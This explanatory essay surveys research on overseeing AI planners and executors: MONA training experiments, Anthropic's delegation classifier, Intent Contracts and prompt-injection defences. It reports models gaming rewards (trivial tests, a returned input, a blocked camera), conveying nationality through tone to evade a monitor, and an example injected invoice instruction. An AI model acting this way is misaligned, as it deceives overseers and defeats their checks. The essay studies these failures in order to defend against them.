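In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, regardless of how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training than the ordinary model but did better on separate tests that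 neither model had written.

The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show any improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it learned. Ten runs of each method gave the same pattern.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

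MONA reached about that level, while ordinary training achieved a much higher, nearly perfect score. A monitor found almost no mentions of nationality in either case. But when the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's didn't. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern.

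This result is relevant whenever one model writes instructions for another. The planner's wording could influence the executor in ways that a person reading the plan wouldn't notice and a search for forbidden words wouldn't find.

The third environment was a small grid in which the model had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The model could cheat by first blocking the camera with a box, then getting both boxes into the hole to score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the original team's released results. The ordinary model cheated in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

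Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a model that already cheated in every game, and the model stopped cheating. MONA therefore does more than keep a model from discovering the trick. In other versions, they added random errors to the approval or let the model look several steps ahead. Looking further ahead helped it complete the task when the approval was poor, but when it looked far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera.

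### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could predict better by trying each step and seeing what happens, but this brings back the problem that MONA is meant to solve. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a second model, which they didn't train, and based the approval on that model's loan decision. The first model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the second model responded to it.

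The shop's owner can still test a plan on a copy of the database before deciding whether to use it. But if a developer trains the planner by rewarding it for how such tests turn out, the planner will learn whatever makes them succeed, including things nobody would approve of. The incentives would be much the same as in ordinary training if the copy were perfect, though an imperfect copy would at least prevent the planner from learning tricks that depend on something the copy lacks.

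Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways for an overseer to decide which steps to approve. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves only steps that would help them do so. This is also the most restrictive, because the overseer has to know how to finish the task. That restriction could be an advantage when the executor is weaker than the planner. An overseer as skilled as the executor would approve work that the executor expects to be able to complete, and would see little value in a plan that only the planner could finish.

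They think it is usually better for the overseer to predict how useful a step will be if the model itself continues, and they set up their main experiments this way. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, would allow a wider range of plans. But traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

In the grid experiments, the approval was calculated using advance knowledge of the intended behaviour, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced these calculations with simple statistical models trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that a model that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted no more than 3,072 steps, compared with about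 a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. So we don't yet know whether longer training would produce a useful model or bring the cheating back.

### Costs and objections

Developers who use MONA give up good plans as well as bad ones when the overseer can't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The loss would be pointless in Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want, but Farquhar and colleagues think it may be worth accepting for tasks with less reliable rewards. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and considered closer monitoring the better first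 step.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't guarantee what a model's aims will be, either. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that a model might have goals that differ from its reward, and might reason towards an action that commits it to a harmful course later. MONA doesn't reward such reasoning, but a model could still learn it because it is useful in other ways.

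One reader of the post expected a model trained this way to learn actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. Someone replied that a fairly weak model would more likely be inefficient than useless. If it is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the overseer will see the menu in the record and can approve going back. They also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click. That seems safe for opening a menu, but less so for steps whose immediate result is already serious.

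Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions. An overseer can often recognise a good step it couldn't have thought of, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, MONA does at least as well as an expert whose predictions supply the approval. Performance on the real task also improved during training in both language-model experiments. In the programming experiment, however, the model was playing a bad programmer and its overseer wasn't, so the result doesn't show a model surpassing its overseer. A direct comparison with an overseer that chooses the actions itself would be more convincing.

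MONA may also need help with exploration, because approval can reward a safe step only after the model has tried it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of agents trained on imperfect rewards, found that training reliably raised the reward but not a hidden measure of safety. It attributes this to agents settling on a rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one.

### Rewarding advice that a weaker model accepts

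A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post suggested a version of MONA that closely resembles the planner-executor arrangement. A weaker, more trusted model would make the decisions, and a stronger model would advise it. The stronger model's reward would depend only on whether the weaker model liked the advice, not on how the task turned out. The stronger model would therefore gain nothing by acting on reasons that the weaker one couldn't follow.

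One respondent objected that if developers train the weaker model further to succeed at the task, it will learn that the stronger model's advice is usually good and accept all of it, so it will no longer limit the stronger model. The respondent called this "pretty fatal", but was much less sure of a second objection. If developers leave the weaker model as it is, the arrangement may lose much of the improvement that reinforcement learning normally brings, and only the weaker model can act in the world.

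The commenter answered that if the weaker model approved everything, the stronger one would get full reward for impressive nonsense. The weaker model would therefore have to keep judging the advice, and could reward only ideas it understood. Another participant thought the suggestion was essentially MONA if the weaker model got no further training. The stronger model would learn to answer the weaker one's questions in advance. With enough training on results, though, the weaker model would end up doing whatever the stronger one recommended.

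A developer who wants the executor to act as a safeguard shouldn't train it on how well this planner's plans turn out, because the executor would learn to stop questioning them.

*Beyond Correctness* trains a planner by rewarding it when a second model successfully finishes the planner's work, which should make plans easier to carry out. But MONA excludes rewards that depend on results, as this one does. A participant in the same discussion had proposed a similar reward and acknowledged that the stronger model might learn to manipulate the weaker one into completing a trick.

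### Taking away the planner's tools

The shop's owner can't retrain the planner, but can decide what it may do. An executor that receives only a plan can't tell when the planner oversteps, because everything in the plan looks like an order. Anthropic describes the same problem in Claude Code when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so any task appears authorised. In auto mode, a classifier therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the user's message is still available for comparison.

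The classifier also reviews risky actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed.

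Intent Contracts, the system in which Wang and colleagues take away the planner's tools altogether, goes further. Each step works like this:

1. The planner writes a short contract for one step. It names the objects to change and the change to make, quotes the user's words that authorise it, and sets limits on scope.
2. Ordinary code confirms that the user really wrote those words, and rejects a goal that contains a command.
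3. The small trusted model compares the goal with the user's messages and writes one command for whatever part it considers authorised.
4. The output goes to the planner, which writes the next contract.

The tests used cooperative models that might misread a request, not planners trying to deceive. The planner was GPT-6.1 Terra and the trusted model was GLM-5.3-Flash. The table compares the earlier results for each model alone with the results of three ways of combining the two models, all on the same 96 requests.

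| Arrangement | Safe completion | Unauthorised action | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 9 | 15 | 77 |
| Small model alone | 4 | 1 | 92 |
| Strong model writes contracts, small model acts | 12 | 10 | 76 |
| Strong model writes commands, small model reviews them | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| Same, but the reviewer also sees the stated goal | 7 | 2 | 87 |

The drop from 15 unauthorised runs to 10 could easily be due to chance, and the count was the same whether the small model reviewed commands or wrote them. The reviewer that saw the goal did better mainly by letting fewer runs change anything, 9 compared with 22 under contracts.

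Contracts were more useful when the planner mixed authorised work with something extra. In one set of small tasks, the experimenters added a harmless request to the planner's copy of the user's message but not to the executor's. The user's own task was completed in 27 of 30 runs with contracts, and in 16 of 30 when a reviewer could only accept or refuse a whole command. The extra work was not done in either case. With a contract, the executor can do only the part the user asked for, so in the shop it could delete the old database and decline to delete the accounts.

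A typical run took 179 seconds with contracts, compared with 25 seconds with the strong model alone. Fewer, larger contracts would be faster, but they seem to be much less safe. In a setup where the planner usually wrote a single contract and the small model did the whole task from it, 15 of 30 runs included an unauthorised action, compared with 3 of 30 on the same requests with a contract for each step. With a single contract, the small model had to decide which objects the user meant, and it often chose badly.

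### A wrong target with a valid quotation

Many of the original runs stopped because the requests used a term that didn't appear on the system. Wang and colleagues reran the requests with a sentence explaining the term. With contracts, 35 runs then finished safely and 29 made an unauthorised change, compared with 21 and 14 for the strong model alone. The split arrangement overstepped about twice as often because it acted more often. Among runs that changed something, the share with an unauthorised change was similar, at 45% with contracts and 40% for the strong model alone.

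All of these errors came from requests that referred to a range of objects, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". Neither arrangement overstepped on the 48 requests that gave an exact identifier or a single ticket.

To see why the executor didn't catch the errors, suppose the shop's owner writes "delete my old test databases". The planner looks at the server and picks three, one of which belongs to the accounts software. Its contract names all three and quotes the owner correctly. The executor can confirm that the owner asked to delete old test databases and that the contract lists databases to delete. But it can't see the server, so it can't check whether each of the three is old, is a test database and belongs to the owner.

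Making the executor more cautious doesn't give it those facts. Wang and colleagues told the executor to decline whenever it couldn't tell that the user had asked for this change to these objects. It declined 10 contracts instead of 5, but unauthorised runs went from 29 to 30. Anthropic accepts a similar weakness in its classifier, which doesn't see tool output either. If the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up.

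The contracts do leave a useful record. In the original test, the contract behind each change named every object that changed, including those that should not have. Someone who knew the server could have read the contract and stopped the command. The shop could also have a short program look up the owner and last use of each database and pass only those facts to the executor. Wang and colleagues say the next step is to let the trusted side check the planner's reading against the environment, but they haven't tested this.

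These experiments used one pair of models, and the 96 requests came from only 16 templates, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. But even a more capable executor with the same information would have to rely on the planner to identify which databases are old.

### Fixing a trusted planner's plan

Hiding tool output from the executor can protect it from instructions that strangers have placed there. A supplier's invoice, for example, might include a line telling any AI that reads it to send customer records somewhere, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Several defences against prompt injection use planning, but they assume that the planner can be trusted and the data cannot. Intent Contracts instead guards against an untrusted planner and assumes that the executor is trustworthy.

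*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the planner writes the whole plan from the user's request before any part of the system reads outside data. If the executor later reads an invoice containing malicious instructions, they can't add a step to the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that this protects the choice and order of actions but not necessarily their details. For example, outside text might still affect the content or recipients of an email the plan calls for.

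Some designs protect the plan's details as well. In *DRIFT* (2025), the planner also records which values each action may take. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the system can block a booking from London to New York, even though booking a flight is part of the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a program and a separate model reads the untrusted data. The second model can supply values to the program but can't change it.

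However, a planner can't specify a value in advance if that value has to come from outside. If the plan is to pay the amount on an invoice, the planner can't specify the right amount before anyone opens the invoice. *PlanGuard* (2026), which checks an agent's actions against an isolated planner's plan, acknowledges a limitation of this kind.

| | Fixed plan | Intent Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted party | Planner | Executor |
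| Who reads outside data | Executor or a separate model, after planning | Planner |
| Main protection | Outside text can't add or reorder steps | The planner can't run a command itself |
| Main gap | A bad plan, or a false value from outside | A wrongly chosen target |

A fixed plan also loses the benefits of revision. The planners Dong and colleagues tested completed many more tasks when they could see the results of earlier steps. For the shop, a fixed plan would work well for the backup and the copy, which shouldn't depend on anything written in a customer record. It would work less well for converting dates the planner hasn't seen, though the planner could include a safe rule to set doubtful records aside for the owner.

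A fixed plan gives no protection if the planner itself is the problem, because it protects harmful steps from change as firmly as useful ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that a system can resist certain injected instructions by permanently withdrawing the vulnerable tools as soon as it reads untrusted data. The paper states explicitly that these proofs don't cover an untrusted planner.

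Wang and colleagues report that studies of AI control, which assume a hostile planner, have found bad intent harder to detect in an abstract plan than in finished work. Models that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, so the owner should test the planner and executor together.
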